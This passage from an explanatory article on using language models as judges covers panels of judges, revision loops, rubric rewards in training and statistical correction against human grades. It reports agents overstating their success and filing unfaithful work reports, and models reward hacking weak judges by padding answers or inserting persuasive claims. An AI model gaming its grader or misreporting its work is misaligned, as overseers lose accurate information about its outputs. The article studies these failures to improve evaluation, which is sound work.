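Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer on 90% of them. Then c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65, and κₚ is about 0.71. If they agreed only as often as independent models would, κₚ would be 0. Unlike simpler measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Models more similar to the judge scored higher, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is explained by accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B,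 though on multiple-choice versions of the same questions Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

These judges had to rely on what they already knew. Giving a judge the right answer in the criterion, or a tool to look it up, should make shared beliefs matter less, although neither study tested this.

### Do panels beat one strong judge?

If judges made independent errors, a majority vote of nine would be far more accurate than any one of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real panels fall short, using nine models from seven families. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth

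n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies.

| Test | Best single judge | Panel of nine |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
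| SNLI (the same question, other texts) | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation is more plausible?) | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| RewardBench (which answer is better?) | 95.5% | 92.7% |

A developer needs gold labels to find out which judge is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, so without labels the panel would be a better choice than a judge picked at random. Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

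These tests involve short texts, and panels might do better with written criteria, since the strongest judges in RuVerBench shared only 16% to 21% of their errors. But when *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested panels on rubric judging, none clearly beat the best single judge. A specialised judging model confidently got 83 items wrong, and the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer on 82 of them.

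Panels seem to work better for finding faults than for voting on a verdict, because each judge can catch faults the others missed. One Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of Song's planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Opus reviews. The mixed pair was only about 4 points ahead of two GPT-5.4 reviews, which could be chance, so much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a group of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) discuss their verdicts before reaching a consensus. The group identified defects in long reasoning traces significantly better than single Claude and Gemini judges, at 8% to 16% of the cost.

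Panels also reduce self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' LiveCodeBench test, a vote of five judges from different model families lowered the ratio for GPT-5's work from 20 to about 4. The judges' accuracy mattered more than the number of families.

### The artifact, the actions or the full reasoning?

A judge that receives only the artifact cannot tell how the worker produced it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined customer-service runs that ended in the correct final state. It found violations, such as breaches of procedure, in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and in 78% of a Mistral model's successes on airline tasks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 (83%) Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect outcome scores. These include faults that a customer might never notice, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, so how much an outcome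 score misses depends on which rules the developer cares about.

Showing the judge the worker's trajectory is not enough if the judge's instructions are only about the result. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gave a small open model the full record and varied what it was asked to judge. Asking it to examine the steps raised its detection rate by 31 percentage points for faults that had not changed the final reply.

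A judge's performance also depends on the form of the evidence it receives. In *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, the judge agreed with people 89% to 97% of the time when it received evidence extracted from the screenshots, but only 58% to 72% when it received the screenshots themselves. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) got its best results by having a model first work out the consequence of each step. Without that stage, one of its judges did better with only the final screen than with all the steps.

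The case against showing the evaluator everything is that text without evidence can sway even a judge with tools. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested workers' written reasoning and found that judged success exceeded true success by about 20 points. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), a single unfounded note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In most of the cases where the note misled a Claude judge, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before abandoning it, so more inspection would not have helped. In DevAI, the trajectory also made the single-call judge more lenient, but not the evaluator agent.

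### What each choice costs

Giving the judge a fresh context takes little extra computation, since it only has to read the request and the work again. Switching to another model from the same company adds little further burden, unless that model is a weaker judge. Using a different company means paying a second supplier, sending it the users' data and checking another judge against people. It can also add false alarms. Song used a keyword count to attribute 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false positives to gaps in the reviewers' own knowledge. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool did not exist. A panel multiplies the number of model calls, and Kohli's first five judges provided 90% as many independent votes as all nine.

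Leaving out the trajectory gives the judge the least to read but hides skipped steps and side effects. If the judge sees the whole trajectory, it has more to read and is exposed to the worker's arguments. A reasonable compromise is to show the actions and tool outputs but not the worker's explanations. *GroundEval* (2026) similarly uses a program to score what an agent observably did, partly because a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately show how it reached its answer.

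The compromise loses some useful evidence, because the explanations sometimes show that a worker knew it was breaking a rule or had guessed the right answer. It also can't remove every explanation, because workers write comments in code and messages to colleagues. The final report to the user needs checking too, as the misleading file reviews reported by Smyth and colleagues showed. A separate call can compare that report with the log after the judge has decided whether the work is done.

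## What changes when the verdict goes back to the worker?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers used verdicts to measure finished work, and the worker never saw them. Many systems now return the verdicts to the worker. In a revision loop, the judge lists what is wrong and the worker tries again. In training, the verdicts become a reward used to update the worker's underlying model. The judge's errors matter more in both cases, because the worker keeps changing its output until it passes, and it can pass by exploiting an error.

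### Workers overrate their own work

In the simplest loop, the worker checks and revises its own work until it judges the result good enough, and it tends to stop too early. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had agents estimate the chance that a coding task would succeed. In one illustration, the estimate was 72% before the agent had written any code and 78% partway through. The true success rates were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three models overestimated their success, even in an adversarial review of the finished patch.

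Running more tests does not always correct this. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated the task's success. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported that it was done. The tests did not cover where the changes were pushed, and the agent had used a different branch from the one the user's pull request was tracking.

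A pilot experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* tested letting such verdicts decide which changes a loop keeps. A simulation of users, which the agent could not access, recorded whether each change helped. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes had no benefit or did harm. When the agent's own verdict decided, the loop accepted every change and lost 19% of its best result. A separate judge that read the full text and every change was not reliable either. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

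The loop did better when simulation results determined which changes were accepted. It did almost as well when the agent learned only whether a change had been accepted as when it also saw the measurements, with average results of 110 and 113. In this small test, most of the benefit came from rejecting bad changes and little from explaining what was wrong with them.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

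In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a system that builds an application in five steps and separates the worker from the evaluator. Agents had confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre, and the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the worker self-critical.

1. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out most technical detail, because a mistake there would spread through everything built on it.
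2. The generator, which is the worker, proposes what it will build in the next stage and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a contract.
3. The generator builds that stage, checks its own work and hands it over.
4. The evaluator uses the running application in a browser. It tests the interface, the requests to the server and the contents of the database.
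5. It grades the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each has a minimum score. If any grade falls below its minimum, the stage fails and the generator receives a description of the faults.

One of these contracts had 27 criteria for a game-level editor. Because the generator helps write the criteria for judging its own work, it might propose checks that it is likely to pass. The engineer did not compare negotiated contracts with ones that the evaluator wrote alone.

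The editor was part of a game-making program. The engineer had the whole program built twice, once by a single agent and once by the full system, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's version looked reasonable, but the characters did not respond to the controls. The full system planned 16 features over ten stages and produced a game that the engineer could play, although a wall in one level was too high to jump. The full system cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. Grading alone can be cheap, as it was in DevAI, but when the verdict goes back to the worker, every new attempt adds to the cost.

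At first, the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this for several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

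This is one engineer's report, not a controlled trial. Besides the evaluator, the full system had a planner, a more ambitious specification and a far larger budget, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. A fairer test would give the single agent the same budget for further attempts. The engineer also tuned the evaluator to match their own judgement and then used that judgement to assess the results, so other users might see less improvement.

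The evaluator's value also depended on the worker's model. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the separate stages and had the evaluator inspect the application only after the build. The evaluator was now an unnecessary expense on tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and, a round later, that the record button captured no sound. Developers who use such a loop should therefore test it again without the evaluator whenever the worker's model changes.

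An earlier experiment with web page design showed that criteria can influence the work before any verdict comes back. The engineer gave the same four criteria to both agents, and even the first designs were better than those made without them. But a phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" made the designs look more alike. Designs generally improved over 5 to 15 rounds, but the engineer often preferred a middle version to the last one, so it is worth keeping every version.

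### The outcomes feature

Anthropic later added this loop to its agent-hosting service, as *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced in May 2026. Users define an "outcome" by describing the task and writing a rubric. A separate grader with its own context window checks each result against the rubric. If a criterion fails, the worker receives an explanation and revises. The loop allows three rounds by default and 20 at most, according to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*.

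Anthropic reports that outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The quality of generated files rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint. These figures come from Anthropic's internal tests, and the announcement does not give the number of tasks or explain how success was measured. If a similar grader and rubric produced the final scores, those scores would partly measure how well the worker had learned to satisfy the grader.

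Nowicki and Bhat (2026) published a complete example in *Outcomes*. The worker had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, with an exact quotation from each source. The grader opened every cited page, searched for the quotation and checked that it supported the claim. It also checked seven topics against specific requirements, such as that a charging company's profit or loss come from its "most recent" annual or quarterly filing with the US securities regulator.

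The first draft met five of the seven requirements. It gave no figure for demand charges (fees based on peak power use), and it took the company's loss from a news article. The second draft cited the regulator's website, but the document was a press release filed there, so the grader rejected it. The third draft cited the annual report's financial data, and the grader passed the brief after 13 minutes in total.

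That last verdict was probably wrong. The figure was for 2024, but the run took place in May 2026, when the company's 2025 report should already have been available. The grader checked the document type carefully but apparently overlooked the words "most recent". Peng and colleagues found the same error, partial satisfaction, in RuVerBench.

Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader tends to approve everything unless the rubric requires evidence. A grader told to check that a brief "covers demand charges" can stop once it finds a paragraph on the subject, but if told to find a dollar figure, it has to look for one. They also recommend listing what the grader should ignore and forbidding likely shortcuts, such as replacing a dead link with a copy of the page on another site. Because the grader uses the same model as the worker, it may still make the same errors or favor that model's output.

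They add that an overly strict grader costs an extra round, while an overly lenient one ends the loop with the bad version still in place. A simple model shows how serious the second problem can be. Suppose each attempt is good with probability p, and the judge passes good work with probability t and bad work with probability f. If attempts are independent and the loop stops at the first pass, the share of accepted work that is good is

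pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. The table uses a judge that passes 90% of good work and 20% of bad work.

| | Accepted within 1 attempt | Within 3 | Within 20 | Good, among accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of attempts are good | 55% | 91% | nearly 100% | 82% |
| One in ten is good | 27% | 61% | 99.8% | 33% |

With 20 attempts, the judge eventually accepts nearly everything, even on tasks where only a third of the accepted work is good. The share of work that passes therefore no longer measures quality once a loop is in use. Real attempts are not independent. Good feedback should improve later attempts, which raises p, but revisions can also remove only the faults the judge notices, which raises f. To measure the quality of delivered work, a developer needs a grader that took no part in the loop.

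### How verdicts become a reward

A revision loop improves one piece of work. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so that answers like those that earned high rewards become more likely. A program can compute the reward for mathematics or code with known tests. For open-ended work, developers increasingly use a rubric. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, calculate it as

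R = Σ wₖgₖ / (sum of the positive wₖ),

where gₖ is 1 if the judge marks criterion k as met and 0 if not, and wₖ is its weight. Undesirable properties have negative weights.

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for an introduction to reinforcement learning. An answer earns 6 points for explaining the agent, the environment and the reward, and 3 for a logical structure, but loses 7 if it confuses the environment with the reward. Suppose the model writes three answers. The first meets both positive criteria and scores 9/9, or 1. The second meets both but confuses the terms, so it scores 2/9, or 0.22. The third has only the structure and scores 3/9, or 0.33.

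A common training method, GRPO, then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Here the advantages are about 1.4, −0.9 and −0.5, so training makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the agent learns nothing from the rubric. In one run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers received full marks in 41% of groups.

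The cost of judging limits the choice of judge. Each training step in Zhou and colleagues' work uses 64 requests, with eight answers per request and about 11.5 criteria per answer, which adds up to 5,888 judge calls. Developers therefore often train with a cheaper judge and save a better one for occasional tests.

Rubric rewards can produce large gains on the measure they target. Zhou and colleagues used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical conversations, which raised its score on 500 held-out HealthBench cases from 23.4 to 52.0. Their own method, RuscaRL, reached 56.4. It shows the model some of the criteria while it writes, varies the share shown for each answer in a group, and withdraws the criteria early in training.

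They then damaged the training rubrics on purpose. The table gives the HealthBench scores, still judged with the original criteria.

| Training rubric | Ordinary rubric reward | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7 | 49.8 |
| Half the criteria removed | 43.2 | 48.1 |
| High and low weights swapped | 8.4 | 11.9 |
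| All signs reversed | 4.3 | 8.2 |

With half the criteria missing, the ordinary method still achieved about 70% of its gain. Wrong weights left the model worse than it was before training. A developer with limited time should therefore check what a rubric rewards and penalises before trying to make it complete. However, the test used the same kind of rubric as the training, so it could not detect a decline in qualities that the rubrics leave out.

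Zhou and colleagues also trained the model with different judges. Two judges, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B, had the same kappa of 0.74 with human experts, but the models trained with them scored 48.9 and 56.6, respectively. Agreement with people on a fixed set of answers was therefore a poor guide to how well a judge worked in training. One possible reason is that training can reward the model for exploiting a judge's errors, so a few easily exploited errors can do more damage than many scattered ones.

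### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two ways this can happen. The judge can credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric can omit something that matters. They measured the first by taking the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint and calculating the share, by weight, that three stronger models all rejected.

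| Training judge | Medical answers | Science answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning how to get undeserved credit. The mix of the judge's errors hardly changed during training, so the model was not finding new ways to mislead it. The judge accepted part of a compound requirement, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The stronger judge made the same kinds of errors about one seventh as often.

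A better judge did not solve the second problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% concerned errors or unwanted content, so making an answer longer could usually raise its score with little risk of losing points.

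In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the divergence during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge graded the same answers to medical questions not used in training. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. Stricter grading alone can't explain this, because it would lower scores throughout without reversing the trend.

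*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the clearest example of harm. After a small Qwen model was trained on medical rubrics, its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's criteria for individual cases, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written to test whether an answer gets the main decision right. The trained model's answers were four times as long. Told "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

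According to the paper, the problem comes from the weighted sum. An answer can earn the same credit for a reminder to drink water as for a correct decision about urgent care, and the reminder is much easier to produce. Edits to the untrained model's answers showed this incentive. Mentioning a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rephrasing changed it.

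Mahmoud and colleagues instead attribute the problem to missing criteria. Both explanations are probably partly right. Grouping the existing criteria and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, with no change to the criteria's wording. That supports the objection to summing criteria, but two thirds of the loss remained. The paper's full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained this way scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model, but it scored higher on the case criteria than the model trained with an ordinary rubric.

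Models can also learn to persuade the judge directly. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model added phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant" to its answers, and the judge often accepted the claim. *OPD Before RL* reports similar claims of correctness, and the answers containing them scored lower when regraded without credit for the claims alone. Separately, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some dimensions of quality declined steadily while the overall rubric score rose.

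This evidence is limited because the experiments mostly used small models that answered questions rather than agents that did long tasks, and the "independent" judges were usually other language models. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges compared science answers without a rubric, and one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs while the other preferred it in 90%. On writing tasks, both almost always preferred the trained model, so rubric training does not always make answers worse.

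*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids unreliable reference judges by using tasks where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. Training against one deliberately weakened verifier lowered the true reward from 0.731 to 0.667, while the verifier reported 0.940. Training against a language model judge raised the true reward to 0.865. An imperfect judge can therefore still be useful for training, depending on whether its errors are easy to exploit.

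### Changing the criteria during training

If a model learns to exploit a fixed list of criteria, one remedy is to keep adding new ones. Rezaei and colleagues compare answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version. Another language model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, typically about eight per request. These can reward good behavior that has just appeared or discourage padding. The original human-written criteria stay in place, and testing uses a fixed set of requests and rubrics so that scores remain comparable.

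The results were better than with fixed rubrics, but much of the improvement on AlpacaEval may come from longer answers. In this test, a model judge compares answers to general requests. The table gives win rates before and after correcting for length.

| Training | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With new criteria, compared with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
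| With new criteria, compared with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Fixed rubrics seemed to add 16 points, but the gain disappeared after the correction. The added criteria brought a real improvement of 2 to 3 points. Adding a fixed set of general requirements did nearly as well on the corrected measure, at 30.3%. On a separate test of difficult science questions, the added criteria raised accuracy from 36.2% to as much as 38.1%.

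Yang and colleagues tried the opposite, hiding a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step so that the model could not rely on any one of them. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science training with their largest model, the stronger judge's score fell from its peak by 21.5 points with the full rubric and by 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden.

Stopping earlier would have helped more. With the full rubric, the score peaked at 67.5% near step 200, well above the 57.4% that the best version with hidden criteria averaged late in training. Finding that peak requires a measure other than the training reward, which kept rising. An occasional test with a stronger judge is one option. Mahmoud and colleagues propose another that needs no judge. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers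 without seeing the rubric:

Δ = average of [log p(answer | request) − log p(answer | request, rubric)],

with each log-probability averaged over the answer's tokens. Δ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four of their main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger models gave their highest score.

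## How can a judge be checked against a few human grades?

A stronger judge can show that a worker has learned to exploit a weaker judge, but both judges may make the same error. If no program can test the work, a developer needs human grades to detect such an error. People usually grade a small sample, which the developer can use to improve the judge and correct its scores.

### Collecting the grades

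1. Choose outputs at random from every worker, including both easy and hard tasks. To compare workers, have people grade the same tasks for each. A developer can include extra outputs of one kind, such as suspected failures, but must record each output's chance of selection so that the calculation can adjust for it.
2. Have two people grade each output independently, criterion by criterion, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
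3. Settle disagreements by having a third person examine the work and both sets of reasons. If people often disagree about a criterion, rewrite it before testing the judge.
4. Compare the judge with the gold labels on each criterion, counting separately the satisfied items it failed and the failed items it passed.
5. Revise the judge's instructions using some of the graded outputs, then test it on the others.

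A judge can be much less accurate on some kinds of criteria than its overall score suggests. In RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 83.0% on coding trajectories, with 87.8% on criteria about planning but only 72.1% on criteria about tool use.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) counts even informal changes to a judge as tuning, such as rewording its prompt after reading a few disagreements with the human grades. The judge will then look more accurate on the outputs used for tuning than on new ones, so the developer should divide the sample into tuning and test sets before looking at any of it.

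### When people understand a rubric and the judge does not

Shi and colleagues followed most of these steps for Trace2Eval, whose judge grades coding agents' work from 0 to 2 on 11 dimensions. Two people with software experience independently graded 56 artifacts, and the researchers revised the rubric until they considered the graders' agreement high. A third person read both sets of grades and reasons, inspected the artifacts and set the final grades. But when the judge received the same rubric, its grades did not match the human grades well enough.

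The human graders had used their experience to fill gaps in the rubric, for example when deciding whether a defect was serious. The researchers therefore rewrote the judge's instructions over several rounds, without changing the dimensions, their weights or the human grades. The new instructions specified what evidence to inspect, how to rate severity, and which dimension a defect belonged to, so that the judge would not penalise it twice. To score robustness, the judge now had to check what the program did after catching an error, including whether it silently ignored the error.

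| After the revisions | Judge | One person (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the final grades on usable (1 or 2) or not (0) | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Kappa with the final grades, all three levels | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Kappa with another person's original grades | 0.14 | 0.34 |

Shi and colleagues take the first row as support for replacing some human grading, but it is weak evidence because a judge that called everything usable would also reach 93% if 7% of the final grades were 0. The second row favours the two people because the third annotator read their grades before setting the final ones. In the last row, which is the fairest comparison, the judge does much worse than a person. Even the two people's kappa of 0.34 is low for a rubric they supposedly applied consistently.

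The results also vary by dimension. On architecture, the judge's kappa with the final grades was 0.39, almost the same as a person's. On robustness it was 0, although all the judge's grades were within one point of the final ones. This would happen if the judge gave every artifact the same grade. The researchers appear to have measured agreement on the artifacts they used to revise the instructions, so agreement could be lower on new work.

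### Correcting a pass rate

A developer who knows a judge's sensitivity (its accuracy on satisfied items) and specificity (its accuracy on failed items) can correct the judge's pass rate by reversing Collot and colleagues' formula.

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the correction raises the good worker's pass rate from an observed 74% to 0.64/0.8, or 80%, and lowers the bad worker's from an observed 26% to 0.16/0.8, or 20%.

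The correction becomes unstable as the judge approaches chance, because the divisor approaches zero. A judge that guesses passes the same share of good and bad work, so its pass rate does not depend on the worker's true rate. The closer the judge is to chance, the more small mistakes in its estimated error rates change the corrected result. The table shows this effect for a worker whose true rate is 80%, when the developer's estimates of sensitivity and specificity are both five points too high or too low.

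| Judge's real accuracy on both kinds of item | Observed pass rate | Corrected, estimates too high | Corrected, estimates too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 77% | 84% |
| 75% | 65% | 75% | 88% |
| 60% | 56% | 70% | 110% |

An impossible result such as 110% at least warns the developer that something is wrong. The 70% in the same row looks perfectly reasonable.

### Prediction-powered inference

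Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It starts with the judge's average score on many outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge on a small random sample:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the ungraded outputs + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the graded ones.

Suppose a worker has produced 1,100 outputs. People grade 100 of them, chosen at random, and pass 80. On those 100, the judge wrongly fails 8 and wrongly passes 2, so it passes 74. It also passes 74% of the other 1,000. On the graded sample, the judge's pass rate is lower than the human one by (8 − 2)/100, or 6 percentage points. Adding those 6 points to the judge's 74% on the other 1,000 gives an estimate of 80% for the share of the worker's outputs that people would pass.

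The uncertainty comes from both samples. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a variance formula, which here works out as

0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000 + (0.10 − 0.06²) / 100 ≈ 0.00116.

The 0.10 is the share of graded outputs on which the judge and people disagree. The square root, 0.034, is the standard error, so the 95% confidence interval is 80% ± 1.96 × 3.4 percentage points, or about 73% to 87%.

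A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's scores a weight λ, chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible:

estimate = human pass rate + λ · (judge's pass rate on ungraded outputs − judge's pass rate on graded ones).

The best λ here is about 0.6. In this example, the judge's pass rate is the same on the graded and ungraded outputs, so the estimate stays at 80%. If the judge had passed 78% of the ungraded outputs, the estimate would be about 82%. With a useless judge, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human grades.

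| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores on 1,000 outputs | 74% | 71.3% to 76.7% |
| 100 human grades alone | 80% | 72.2% to 87.8% |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 80% | 71.9% to 88.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80% | 73.3% to 86.7% |
| PPI++ | 80% | 74.4% to 85.6% |

The raw scores have the narrowest interval, but it excludes 80%. The correction does slightly worse than the human grades alone because it uses those grades only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores that people passed 80 of the 100. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large random samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction. With PPI++, the 100 human grades give an estimate about as precise as 194 human grades would on their own.

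The gain was smaller on a real safety benchmark in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026), where a model judged 568 conversations with AI assistants for security risks. The model rated about 65.5% of them risky, compared with 52.5% for experts. Combining 100 expert grades with the model's verdicts was as informative as having 143 to 157 expert grades alone, depending on the version of the method.

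Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference fails if the graded outputs have a different pass rate from the new ones. Suppose people graded an older set in which half the outputs were good. A judge that is right on 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones would wrongly pass as many as it wrongly failed. The average difference between its grades and the human grades would then be zero, so the method would leave its 74% pass rate on the new outputs unchanged. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 80%, as long as the judge's error rates had not changed.

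### Error rates from another worker

A judge's error rates often change from one worker to another. In the earlier example of two workers, the judge passed twice the share of worker B's bad results as of worker A's, so B scored 65% although only half its results were good. Correcting B's score with the judge's error rates on A's work gives 64%, still above A's corrected score of 60%. Correcting it with the error rates on B's own work gives the true 50%.

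*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The divisor (sensitivity + specificity − 1) was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
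|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate grades | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the wrong answer worse, and the separate one was too uncertain to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the difference. Fiedler recommends measuring the divisor for each worker before sharing error rates. That may not be enough, because on mathematics questions the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind even though the two models' divisors were not clearly different and their accuracy was almost equal.

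A judge can agree closely with people and still get a comparison wrong. In a simulated example by Arawjo, a judge that favours long answers compares two versions of a feedback tool, one of which writes more briefly. The brief version is really 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but the judge's scores show no difference, even though their agreement with human grades is high (an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). With 15 human grades for each version, prediction-powered inference estimates that the brief version is 1.43 points better, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

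In wider simulations, Arawjo counted how often a statistical test on raw judge scores found a difference that did not exist, which should happen 5% of the time. For ratings on a scale, this false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a precise but biased judge produces a consistent false difference. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher kappa reduced the risk, but tests using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still give false positives about 37% of the time. Arawjo therefore recommends correcting the scores even when agreement looks high.

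### How many human grades are enough?

Arawjo advises at least 30 human grades per worker and sets 15 as the minimum. The judge should also be good enough to justify the effort. If ρ is the correlation between human and judge grades, m the number of human grades and N the total number of outputs, the human grades are worth about

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)).

The judge in the worked example has a ρ² of 0.53. Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4, where each human grade is worth about one and a half grades without the judge, and not using the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. The formula helps in planning, but until someone has graded the sample, the developer has to guess ρ² from a similar judge.

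Merad and colleagues suggest collecting at least 50 human grades in each group analysed separately before using the ordinary interval. With fewer, they use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small evaluations and warns against using them with fewer than 100 outputs. Collecting more human grades avoids this problem.

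Thirty human grades may be enough to estimate a worker's pass rate but not a judge's false positive rate. If a worker fails 10% of the time, a random sample of 30 contains about three failures. A judge that catches only 37% of failures would still catch all three about 5% of the time. A developer worried about undetected failures should therefore have people grade extra outputs that look suspicious.

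Lee and colleagues suggest starting with ten satisfied and ten failed items, then using the judge's errors on them to decide how many more of each kind to grade. In their example, about 200 grades give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. That example is unusually favourable because the judge passes 30% of outputs, which gives a corrected pass rate of 0%, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the judge passed 50%, their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide with 100 grades of each kind.

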